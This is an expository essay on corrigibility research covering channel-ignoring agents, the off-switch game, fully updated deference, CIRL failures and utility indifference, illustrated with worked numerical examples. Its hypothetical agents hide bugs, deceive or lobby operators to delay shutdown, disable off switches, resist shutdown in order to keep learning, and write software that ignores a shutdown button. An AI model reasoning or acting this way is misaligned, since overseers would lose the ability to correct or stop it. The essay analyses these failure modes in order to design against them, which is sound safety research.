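# How an agent can ignore one channel of its own influence

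## Why a flawed agent might need to separate the effects of its actions

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on their expected effects. An agent ignores a channel of its own influence when it chooses as if its action could not change some variable that it can in fact change. Researchers in AI safety took up this idea because people who build an AI system may give it the wrong goal. A capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to stop its builders from discovering the error or acting on it. If the system ignored its influence on their decisions when choosing what to do, that reason might disappear.

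The builders want the agent to be corrigible. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum conditions. The agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any agents it builds must be corrigible too. The central requirement is that the agent does not resist or manipulate its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Active help is a stronger form of corrigibility, and some designers might prefer to do without it.

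These conditions reflect a kind of self-doubt. A corrigible agent reasons as if it were incomplete and "potentially flawed in dangerous ways", in the words of *Corrigibility*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. The "hard problem of corrigibility" is to build an agent that reasons this way throughout. Making an agent ignore a channel is a much less ambitious goal. The designers pick one kind of influence that a possibly flawed agent should not use and remove it from the agent's calculation.

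### Counting every effect

An expected-utility maximiser gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights the numbers by probability and picks the action with the highest average. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of effects, so if an action makes correction less likely, the agent counts the resulting change in outcomes like any other. Soares and colleagues point out that it does not help for the agent to learn that it has the wrong goal. An agent that maximises a utility function U, and discovers that its programmers meant to give it a different function, will still rate the switch by U, and by that measure switching is nearly always a loss.

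Suppose an agent finds a bug in its own software and can either report it or hide it. A report leads to a repair, which is worth +5 by the agent's utility function. It also alarms the operators and raises the chance of shutdown from 10 to 50 percent. Shutdown lowers the agent's utility by 20, so the extra 40 percentage points lower its expected utility by 8. Reporting the bug is therefore worth 5 − 8 = −3 relative to hiding it, so the agent hides it. If the agent ignores the effect on shutdown, reporting is worth +5, so it reports the bug.

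The agent has reason to leave out the 8 and keep the 5, even though both come from the same doubtful utility function, because the two errors have different consequences. The operators can still notice and correct a wrong 5, but a wrong 8 leads the agent to withhold the information they need. The 8 is also more suspect, since operators mostly shut an agent down when they think something is wrong with it. Stuart Russell and Patrick LaVictoire planned to build on that observation in *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A person would press a shutdown button because the agent's utility function was making it behave badly, so the press is evidence that the function is wrong.

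One could instead penalize the agent for hiding things. A penalty of 4 would be enough here, since hiding would then score −4 and reporting −3. Soares and colleagues reject this approach. The agent still gains from the operators' ignorance, so the penalty gives it a motive to look for ways of keeping them ignorant that fall outside the definition of hiding, such as burying the bug deep in a log that nobody reads. They compare the penalty to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. They expect that good designs will not work by "blocking out particular channels" of bad behaviour while the motive for it remains.

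In that warning, "channels" are the routes by which an agent could resist. Ignoring a channel, in the sense defined above, leaves those routes open but removes what the agent would gain by taking them, so the warning does not count against it. Once the agent leaves the chance of shutdown out of its calculation, it loses 5 and gains nothing by burying the bug in a log. This protection covers only the variable that the designers named. If they named only shutdown and the operators respond to bug reports by cutting the agent's budget, the agent counts the budget cut in full and may still hide the bug.

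A better reward function might not be enough to make an agent accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that no single reward function, maximised in the ordinary way, meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for shutdown across a particular class of problems. In these problems, the agent can shut down for a reward of zero, tamper with its reward to obtain more than twice the normal maximum for ever after, and reach catastrophes that its reward function wrongly scores as positive. The class is defined to include tampering that yields a very high reward, so the result does not show that every maximiser resists correction.

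### A report that the agent never sends

Leaving an effect out can also make an agent less useful. In a variant of the example, the agent has noticed something odd that a report would not fix. Writing the report lowers the agent's utility by 1. The report's only benefit is that it helps the operators make a better decision about whether to let the agent continue, which is worth 6 by the agent's own utility function. An ordinary maximiser sends the report, for a net gain of 5. An agent that ignores its influence on the operators' decision gives each possible decision the same probability whether or not it sends the report. That leaves only the loss of 1, so it never sends the report, even if the better decision were worth 600.

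Making an agent ignore a channel of its influence removes a motive to mislead people but doesn't give it a motive to inform them, so a designer who wants informed operators has to provide that motive another way. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find this gap in a rule called causal indifference, under which an agent prepares for every instruction it might receive but disregards its own influence on which one arrives. The rule "does not incentivise the agent to properly inform the human". Their standard for a controllable agent therefore has a separate requirement that the agent ensure vigilance, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. The agent also has to obey the request and keep shutdown harmless.

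### Intervening and conditioning

Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, set up the problem with three variables. A is the agent's action, C is the outcome the agent cares about, with utility U(C), and B is the channel, a variable through which A can change C. In their illustration, C is the reward an AI receives and B is the source code of the program that computes it. In the bug example, A is whether the agent reports or hides the bug, B is whether the operators shut the agent down, and C is everything that follows.

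The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(B=b | do(A=a)) × E[U(C) | do(A=a), B=b],

where the sum runs over the possible values b. The first factor is the probability that B comes out as b if the agent does a. The second is the average utility in that case. An agent that ignores B uses a different sum:

V(a) = Σ Q(b) × E[U(C) | do(A=a), do(B=b)].

The weights Q(b) are the same for every action the agent compares, so no action gets credit for making a favourable b more likely. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, by Armstrong, describes a step of this kind as making the variable artificially independent of the action. In the bug example, the choice of Q does not affect the decision. If Q gives shutdown a chance of 10 percent, reporting scores 5 − 2 = 3 and hiding scores −2; at 50 percent, the scores are −5 and −10. Reporting scores 5 more in both cases. Q matters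 a great deal when the value of an action depends on whether shutdown comes, as it does for an agent deciding whether to pack up its work. Proposals differ on where Q should come from.

The other change is from "B=b" to "do(B=b)". In a causal model, each variable except the agent's action has a function that computes it from its causes and some randomness. The intervention do(B=b) replaces B's function with the constant b and leaves B's causes unchanged. Conditioning on B=b keeps the function and means learning that B equals b, then revising one's beliefs about what might have caused it.

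Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the agent has a serious fault. Operators shut down a seriously faulty agent 90 percent of the time and a sound one 10 percent of the time. The joint probabilities are:

| | Operators shut it down | Operators leave it on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| No serious fault | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

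Someone who learns that the operators shut the agent down should raise the probability of a serious fault from 20 percent to 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent. A random power cut has nothing to do with faults, so learning that one stopped the agent should leave the probability at 20 percent. Under the intervention do(B=shutdown), the probability also stays at 20 percent, even if the operators caused the shutdown.

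The other column is more worrying for a flawed agent. Given that the operators leave it on, the chance of a serious fault falls to 0.02/0.74, under 3 percent. An agent that makes its plans conditional on not being shut down therefore plans as though it were almost certainly sound. Soares and colleagues found a related problem in an early proposal for a shutdown button, where the agent in effect conditions on nobody pressing the button. Such an agent has an incentive to get the button pressed whenever it receives bad news, as if this kept the bad news from happening. They compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news" and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might avoid it. Intervening on B is one way to reason counterfactually.

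Intervening on an event can make an agent do worse even when it has no influence over that event, a problem raised in the discussion under Taylor and Olah's post. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, a person presses a button only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the person presses the button, a staple is worth 2 if they don't, and any mismatch is worth nothing. The agent does best by making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns 2.5 on average. But an agent that intervenes on the button treats a press as 50 percent likely whatever the coin shows. It therefore values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1, so it always makes paperclips and earns only 1.5 on average.

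One participant thought this was the right behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button. Another replied that an agent should be able to respond to signs of a coming shutdown, for instance by starting to wind down safely, without trying to affect whether the shutdown happens. The second view seems stronger for an agent that may be flawed. In the table above, the operators' decision is the best evidence the agent has about its own faults, and it loses that evidence if it intervenes on the decision.

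### Ignoring, leaving alone and holding constant

An agent that ignores its influence on a variable may still change that variable a great deal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) distinguishes an agent that does not intend to affect some part of the world from one that tries not to influence it and one that tries to keep it constant. The difference is easier to see when that part of the world would change even if the agent did nothing. We can show this by adding an outside audit to the bug example. The chance of shutdown is 10 percent today, and the audit will raise it to 30 percent if the agent does nothing. Shutdown still counts as a loss of 20 for the agent.

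| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value apart from shutdown | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the bug | 70% | +5 | −9 |
| Stay silent | 30% | 0 | −6 |
| Obstruct the audit | 10% | −1 | −3 |

An agent that ignores its influence on shutdown considers only the values in the middle column, so it reports the bug. An agent that must leave the chance of shutdown unaffected stays silent, because silence leaves the chance at 30 percent, as it would have been without the agent's influence. An agent that must hold the chance constant obstructs the audit, because only obstruction keeps the chance at today's 10 percent. An ordinary maximiser would also obstruct the audit, but for different reasons.

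Leaving things unaffected is attractive as a general safety rule, and researchers have tried to measure how much an agent affects the world. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for machine learning, describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare a summary of the world under the agent's policy with the same summary if the agent did nothing. But this measure counts wanted consequences as impact too. An agent told to build someone a house while having little impact might score better by building the house and then preventing the owner from moving in.

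Ignoring a channel avoids this difficulty because it doesn't penalize change, but for the same reason it doesn't protect against side effects. In the table, the agent that ignores shutdown changes the chance of shutdown by 40 percentage points, more than either of the other two agents. Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects and restrict their method to variables they call stable, which an agent is unlikely to damage unless it is trying to.

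An agent might also not keep such a rule. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent using it would not want to replace it, either in itself or in a successor. In an example from the Alignment Forum entry *Reflective stability*, a paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal because it would build only more paperclip maximisers, while an agent that accepts any good enough plan may also accept building a maximiser. Demski explains in *Understanding Trust* that this matters for safety because a system that starts out with the right properties must also have no motive to remove them later. Ignoring a channel does not by itself make an agent reflectively stable. If a successor that resists its own shutdown would run a little faster, an agent that ignores shutdown counts the extra speed but not the shutdowns that the successor will prevent.

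## An agent that is uncertain about its own goal

Designers who make an agent ignore a channel have to choose the channel in advance. They could avoid that choice if the agent had its own reasons to want correction. An agent that knows its goal may be wrong could treat a person's objection as evidence about the right goal. It would then lose that evidence if it prevented the objection.

### The off-switch game

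*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea with a robot, a human and one possible action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but does not know what the action is worth to her. She knows, although she cannot write down her utility function for the robot.

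Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

In general, when the human chooses rationally, the gain from waiting over the next best option is

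Δ = min{ E[U | U>0] × P(U>0), E[−U | U<0] × P(U<0) },

where U is the value of the action. The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, which is 6 here. The second is its advantage over acting at once, which is 4. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

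The robot gains from waiting only because the human's veto is linked to the value of the action. If she pressed the switch at random and let the action through with probability q, waiting would be worth 2q, which is at most 2. An agent that intervenes on the button in its calculations, in the sense of do(B=b), removes the same link. The uncertain robot leaves the button alone because it can learn from a press, while the agent that ignores the channel leaves it alone because it doesn't count changing the outcome as a gain.

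### Growing confidence

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

These figures assume that the human never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, and that the robot thinks the action is good with probability p. Waiting is then worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. If the robot thinks the action is probably good, it prefers to wait only if e is less than 1 − p, which means it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong about the action. For example, a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good will act without waiting for a human who errs 2 percent of the time.

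Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the human's utility has reason to wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a similar condition for a model in which the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If her rationality is limited, a robot that is certain of her preferences will disable its off switch.

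Sometimes the robot should override the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same rule applies to a robot that is confident and wrong. Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that any agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees no corrective value in being overridden, would gain from making an override less likely. This includes an agent with a good goal, because it can manage the few people who hold the veto without harming anyone else very much.

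Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The gain can also disappear if the robot might mishear the human's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) describes an assistant that is considering booking a hotel for a user and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so a 2 percent chance of mishearing is enough to make it book without asking. Neth adds that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information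 because it could be misleading. An agent that is not certain to update its beliefs correctly may do the same, and exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

The agents discussed so far are uncertain about which of several goals is right. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* calls for a different kind of doubt, in which the agent sees itself as its programmers do and thinks it dangerous to take large or strange actions without asking. When such an agent calculates that an action has extremely high utility, it distrusts the calculation and shows it to the programmers. It also doubts its own prediction of how they would correct it.

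An expected-utility maximiser that is merely uncertain about its goal averages over its hypotheses and takes the action with the best average. If it believes that the programmers know something about its goal, it has a reason to extract that information and then act without them. In Arbital's extreme case, it takes the programmers apart to study them molecule by molecule. The agent should instead allow that its formula for learning from the programmers may be wrong, in a sense "that isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

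Arbital's *Corrigibility* entry illustrates the difficulty with the example of an agent that wants to maximise people's inner happiness. The agent has narrowed down what this means to two hypotheses, that a certain opiate makes people happiest or that a certain stimulant does. It starts giving people the opiate, and they resist. The agent takes this as evidence against the first hypothesis and switches to the stimulant. If the programmers now try to turn it off, it resists them, because it has no remaining hypothesis under which stopping is better.

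The agent learned from people's objections. But it gave probability zero to the hypothesis that people do not want to be drugged, and a Bayesian agent cannot raise a probability of zero, no matter how much evidence it sees. In terms of the off-switch game, it has become certain that its action is good, so it gains nothing by waiting for permission.

Arbital suggests that the right kind of self-doubt may have a simple core that does not depend on the details of human values, so aliens who wanted to build a corrigible AI might need the same principle. Without a formal version of it, designers would have to rely on training. The entry warns that an agent that seems corrigible while it is weaker than humans might behave differently once it is more capable. It recommends keeping specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, and treating any general self-doubt as a backup.

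### Fully updated deference

An agent may resist shutdown even while it is still very uncertain about its goal, if it expects to learn more later. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an agent that has ruled out one of three possible utility functions. It gives the other two a probability of 50 percent each and believes that humans know which is right. We can add numbers to this example. Suppose each function assigns 100 to its own best outcome, 0 to the other function's best outcome, and 50 to an even mixture of the two. Humans are less capable than the agent but pursue the right function, so they achieve 70 without the agent.

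| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the two functions | 50 |
| Pursue the average of the two | 50 |
| Shut down and leave matters to the humans | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then pursue it | 95 |

If the agent had only the first three options, it would shut down willingly. The fourth option is better, even after the agent subtracts 5 for learning, so the agent resists shutdown now because it expects to know more later. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model. In the off-switch game, the robot learns about its goal only from the human's decision, and they say that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

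The agent defers to people only if it thinks that their actions do well by the true function, whichever function that is. In that case it can learn the true function by watching them, so designers can't keep it deferring while also making it believe that it can't find out which function is right. If its uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, it has no reason to defer to people. It will eventually run out of evidence and maximise the average of the remaining functions, just as it would maximise a fixed goal.

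With the fourth option, people get 95 instead of 70 if one of the two functions describes what they want, but they are worse off if both functions are wrong, as in the case of the opiates and stimulants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about how likely it is that both functions are wrong.

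Russell replied that an agent becomes certain of a very bad goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero at the start. If the starting beliefs rule out the exact truth but include something very close to it, he thought people would still do far better than they could unaided. He also expected the agent to ask permission to keep observing, unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it can foresee that point and defend itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values.

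According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. Russell is right that this problem does little harm if the agent's hypotheses include the truth and it learns well. But designers want an off switch largely for cases in which the hypotheses or the learning have gone wrong, and in those cases the agent's uncertainty does not protect them.

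Arbital suggests one direction for research, based on a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told him that either choice will be wrong. An agent with a similar belief about itself would expect any conclusion it reached about its goal to be wrong, even after allowing for this, unless the conclusion was to shut down. Arbital does not turn the analogy into a decision rule.

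### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single mistake can remove an agent's reason to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goal from her behaviour. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The agent considers both values of θ equally likely, but the human knows which is correct and tells the agent which action to take.

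There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers made a sign error, which makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so although the agent is still uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human's instructions, nothing it learns can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases.

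Giving the human a shutdown instruction doesn't help by itself, because the faulty agent ignores that too. Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the agent to obey it. The human can ask for the safe action first and order a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty agent can reach the risky outcome by a route where the instruction is unavailable, it does so, and the loss of 50 occurs again. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound agent shut down at once. Carey also tries a simple version of utility indifference, which compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, and finds that the agent avoids the shutdown button for even a trivial benefit.

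Wrong starting beliefs about θ can produce the same failures. An agent may also model its own actions too coarsely. Carey considers a safeguard in which the agent first copies the human, and acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted her choices well. Suppose the agent represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. Each time the human chooses the good one, the agent's prediction looks correct, but when the agent starts to act alone, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the agent passes the test and then ignores shutdown instructions forever.

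Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors. He recommends a small module that checks for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough to verify. The agent must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, even if its reward function or starting beliefs are wrong. This requirement brings back the problem of removing an agent's motive to use its influence.

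### An assistant that knows something the human does not

In Carey's example, the agent has the wrong reward function. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant may bypass the human even if it has the right reward function and she is perfectly rational. In the paper's model, the human and the assistant may each know things the other doesn't.

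In one example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
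|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average payoff is 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. Asking about modern code is worth 2.5 on average, because the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75, so the best policy runs code without asking the user half the time.

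The assistant sometimes asks less often when the user knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, it always asks if the user can see only the first digit of the version number, but if she can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send a short message can also make it ask less often. If it can pass on everything it has observed, though, there is an optimal policy in which it always asks.

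Garber and colleagues assume that there is a single decision, that getting the human's feedback doesn't itself reduce the payoffs, and that the human and the assistant have exactly the same payoffs. In these examples, the human gets a higher payoff when the assistant bypasses her. Bypassing her becomes a problem if the payoffs leave out something she cares about.

### Ranking deference above the task

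The proposal by Nayebi rewards deference directly, so it does not need the agent to be uncertain about what people want, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

The first score is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The second penalises any change in the expected availability of the off switch. The third rewards telling the truth, and the fourth penalises actions that change what the agent could achieve on a range of other goals. The fifth is the ordinary value of the task, which lies between −B and B. The weights fall from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough that no success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. One of the conditions on the weights is α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

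In the file example, B is 5. With weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1, the first part of the sum is 46 higher for asking first than for running the code at once. The task can make a difference of at most 10, so the assistant always asks. If it says nothing else, this lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. Nayebi's version of the game also lets the assistant send messages. If it tells the user which kind of code it wrote, she can refuse both bad combinations, and the average rises to 2.

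Nayebi's first theorem states that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible changes, and only then pursues the task. This holds regardless of what the agent and the human each know, and even if the human makes mistakes, because the agent earns its reward for waiting whether she says yes or no. The second theorem covers an agent that has learned the scores imperfectly. The agent's chance of breaking one of these rules is at most a constant times the size of its errors, and larger gaps between the weights make the constant smaller.

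A corrigible agent can still be harmful if the people who oversee it make bad decisions. Nayebi therefore borrows two requirements from Carey and Everitt, that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless, to show that people benefit on average.

The third theorem extends the results to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, provided that the new agents inherit the five scores. It requires three safety margins to each exceed a bound on how much all later rounds could matter to the agent. One margin is smaller than α₄, but a single later round could make a difference of more than 8α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so the theorem covers only agents that barely plan ahead. The theorem also guarantees that people benefit on average, but only if every safe round is worth at least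 B, which is already the maximum, and even then the guarantee allows for no error.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Designers would also need reliable measures of honesty and impact. Nayebi says that current measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (units of text) but need richer data before they can cover agents that use tools for hours.

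Nayebi's agent defers because its designers put deference first, so it would defer even if it were certain of its goal. This avoids the main weakness of the off-switch game, where an uncertain agent values correction as information and stops deferring when it no longer needs the information or can get it elsewhere. The hard problem of corrigibility requires an agent that also allows for errors its own model cannot express, even though correcting such an error looks like a mistake according to that model. None of these works uses self-doubt alone to determine which effects an agent should ignore. Arbital describes the self-doubt but gives no rule, while Carey's module and Nayebi's second score both protect a switch that the designers have specified.

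## A shutdown button and a compensating payment

If designers have to name the channel an agent should ignore, a shutdown button is a natural place to start. Soares and colleagues built a small model of one because shutdown is a blunt form of correction and the model is small enough to show exactly where a proposal fails. They did not expect anyone to attach such a button to a real agent.

In the model, the agent first takes an action, a₁. It then makes an observation, o, which includes whether the programmers have pressed the button and may also include other information, such as how its work has turned out. Finally, it takes a second action, a₂, either shutting down or carrying on. Only a₁ can change the chance of a press, because a₂ comes too late.

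The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal function N is their first attempt to describe the task, and they don't trust it. The shutdown function S gives high scores to a safe shutdown. They want to combine N and S into a single function U that meets five conditions. An agent that maximises U must shut down after the shutdown button is pressed. It must have no incentive to prevent a press. It must also have no incentive to cause one, either by pressing the button itself or in some other way. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should maximise N.

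### Setting a price on shutdown

The simplest combination scores the outcome by N if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does. However, S has no natural scale. Adding 100 to every score in S makes no difference to an agent that maximises S alone, but it matters greatly to an agent that can choose whether the world is scored by S or N.

Suppose that honest work is worth 10 if the agent stays on, and that it leaves a 50 percent chance of a press. The agent could also deceive the programmers, which lowers the chance to 10 percent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either trick takes time and lowers the value of the work to 9. The agent's choice then depends on the score for shutting down:

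| Score for shutting down | Work honestly | Deceive | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the score is low, the agent will give something up to keep the button from being pressed. If the score is high, it will give something up to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button, it may do harm on purpose so that the programmers will press it. Soares and colleagues prove that the first problem arises in general when the score is low enough, and the second when it is high enough. In this example a score of 10 removes both motives, because shutdown is then worth exactly as much as the best work the agent could do.

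*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows the same pattern in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and predicts its small world perfectly. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, do nothing, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining effort on lobbying. An electric car always earns it 1. A petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. If the agent never lobbies, they press the button at the end of the sixth step.

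For each step of lobbying, the agent gives up one petrol car, which would have earned it 2. It gains 10 for each step the button press is delayed, because 10 petrol cars earn 20 and 10 electric cars earn 10. With no lobbying power, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and switches to electric ones after the press. It lobbied for a later press at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. When one lobbying step could delay the press by a step and a half or more, the press never came within the factory's lifetime. When one lobbying step could delay it by five steps, the agent needed to lobby only about once every five steps.

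With the lobbying power at 0.6, Holtman then varied what an electric car earns after the button press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the figure was 1 or 1.5, and for an earlier one when it was 2.5. At exactly 2, it did not lobby, because it earned as much after the press as before. Designers who relied on this would have to find the right figure before they started the agent. If people chose the figure when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about the figure instead.

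Even a correctly set payment becomes wrong when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery, it can expect more from N than before, so it gains a reason to block the button. After a setback, an agent with a fixed reward for shutdown would instead rush to press the button and collect the reward. The setback case comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces the passage.

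### A payment that the agent calculates for itself

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in a technical report in 2010. As Holtman explains Armstrong's idea, the designers don't need to know the balancing figure in advance, because they can program the agent to work it out at the time of the press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the combined function is

U = N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

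U = S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does.

The payment f(a₁) is only a term in the agent's utility function, so nobody has to hand anything over. Its size must make the two cases equally good on average, whatever first action the agent takes:

E[N | no press; a₁] = E[S + f(a₁) | press; a₁].

Here the semicolon marks the action that the agent takes, and the bar marks what it conditions on. Since f(a₁) is the same for every observation, it comes out of the average, which gives

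f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁].

The first term gives the agent the normal utility it would have expected without a press, so it gains nothing by blocking the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it gains nothing by causing a press.

To see that the motive disappears completely, let p be the chance of a press after a₁. The expected value of the action is

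(1 − p) × E[N | no press; a₁] + p × (E[S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)).

By the definition of f, the bracket equals E[N | no press; a₁]. The whole sum therefore does too, and p drops out. In the earlier example, honest work now scores 10 and both tricks score 9, regardless of how much they change the chance of a press or how S scores a shutdown. The agent won't give up any normal utility to change that chance.

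The agent still shuts down after a press. By then its first action is in the past, so the payment adds the same amount to every remaining option, and the agent picks the option that S ranks highest. This also keeps the payment's definition from being circular. The payment depends on what the agent will do after a press, but that choice depends only on S, so one can work out the choice first. In a task with many steps, the agent needs a separate payment for every history that might precede a press.

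### No reason to keep the button working

The expected value of a first action no longer contains S, so the agent gives no weight to what happens if it has to shut down. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this takes a little effort and lowers the value of the project from 10 to 9. If the agent skips this step and someone presses the button, the machines keep running, which has a value of −1,000 under S.

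| | Value by N without a press | Score by S after a press | Payment | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that halt | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Machines that keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The payment fully makes up for the damage, so the agent prefers the dangerous software in both cases. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving in normal utility and however large the loss in shutdown utility. The agent therefore fails the condition on building other agents.

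More generally, Carey and Everitt point out that an indifferent agent has no need to preserve any shutdown apparatus that it would use only during a shutdown. If the apparatus contains parts that would help with the task, the agent has a reason to take them. The programmers would then lose their button, even though the agent wasn't trying to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference can produce an agent that obeys every request it actually receives. But one of their assumptions is that the agent will still be able to obey after any first action that is best by N, which excludes the case of the building site.

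It is hard to say how much effort an agent should put into preserving its ability to shut down. An agent that maximises N before a press will put in none, so the last of the five conditions is in tension with the one about building other agents. Soares and colleagues also reject preserving this ability "at all costs", since an agent that did so might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The programmers would also have to define a safe shutdown. If the agent stops all its machines at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it has to take down everything it has started to build, parts of it will need to run for hours or days.

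### Managing the news

An agent that maximises E[N | no press; a₁] behaves exactly like an agent that maximises N and is certain that nobody will press the button. This is harmless if a press is unrelated to how well things go, but the agent can make the two related.

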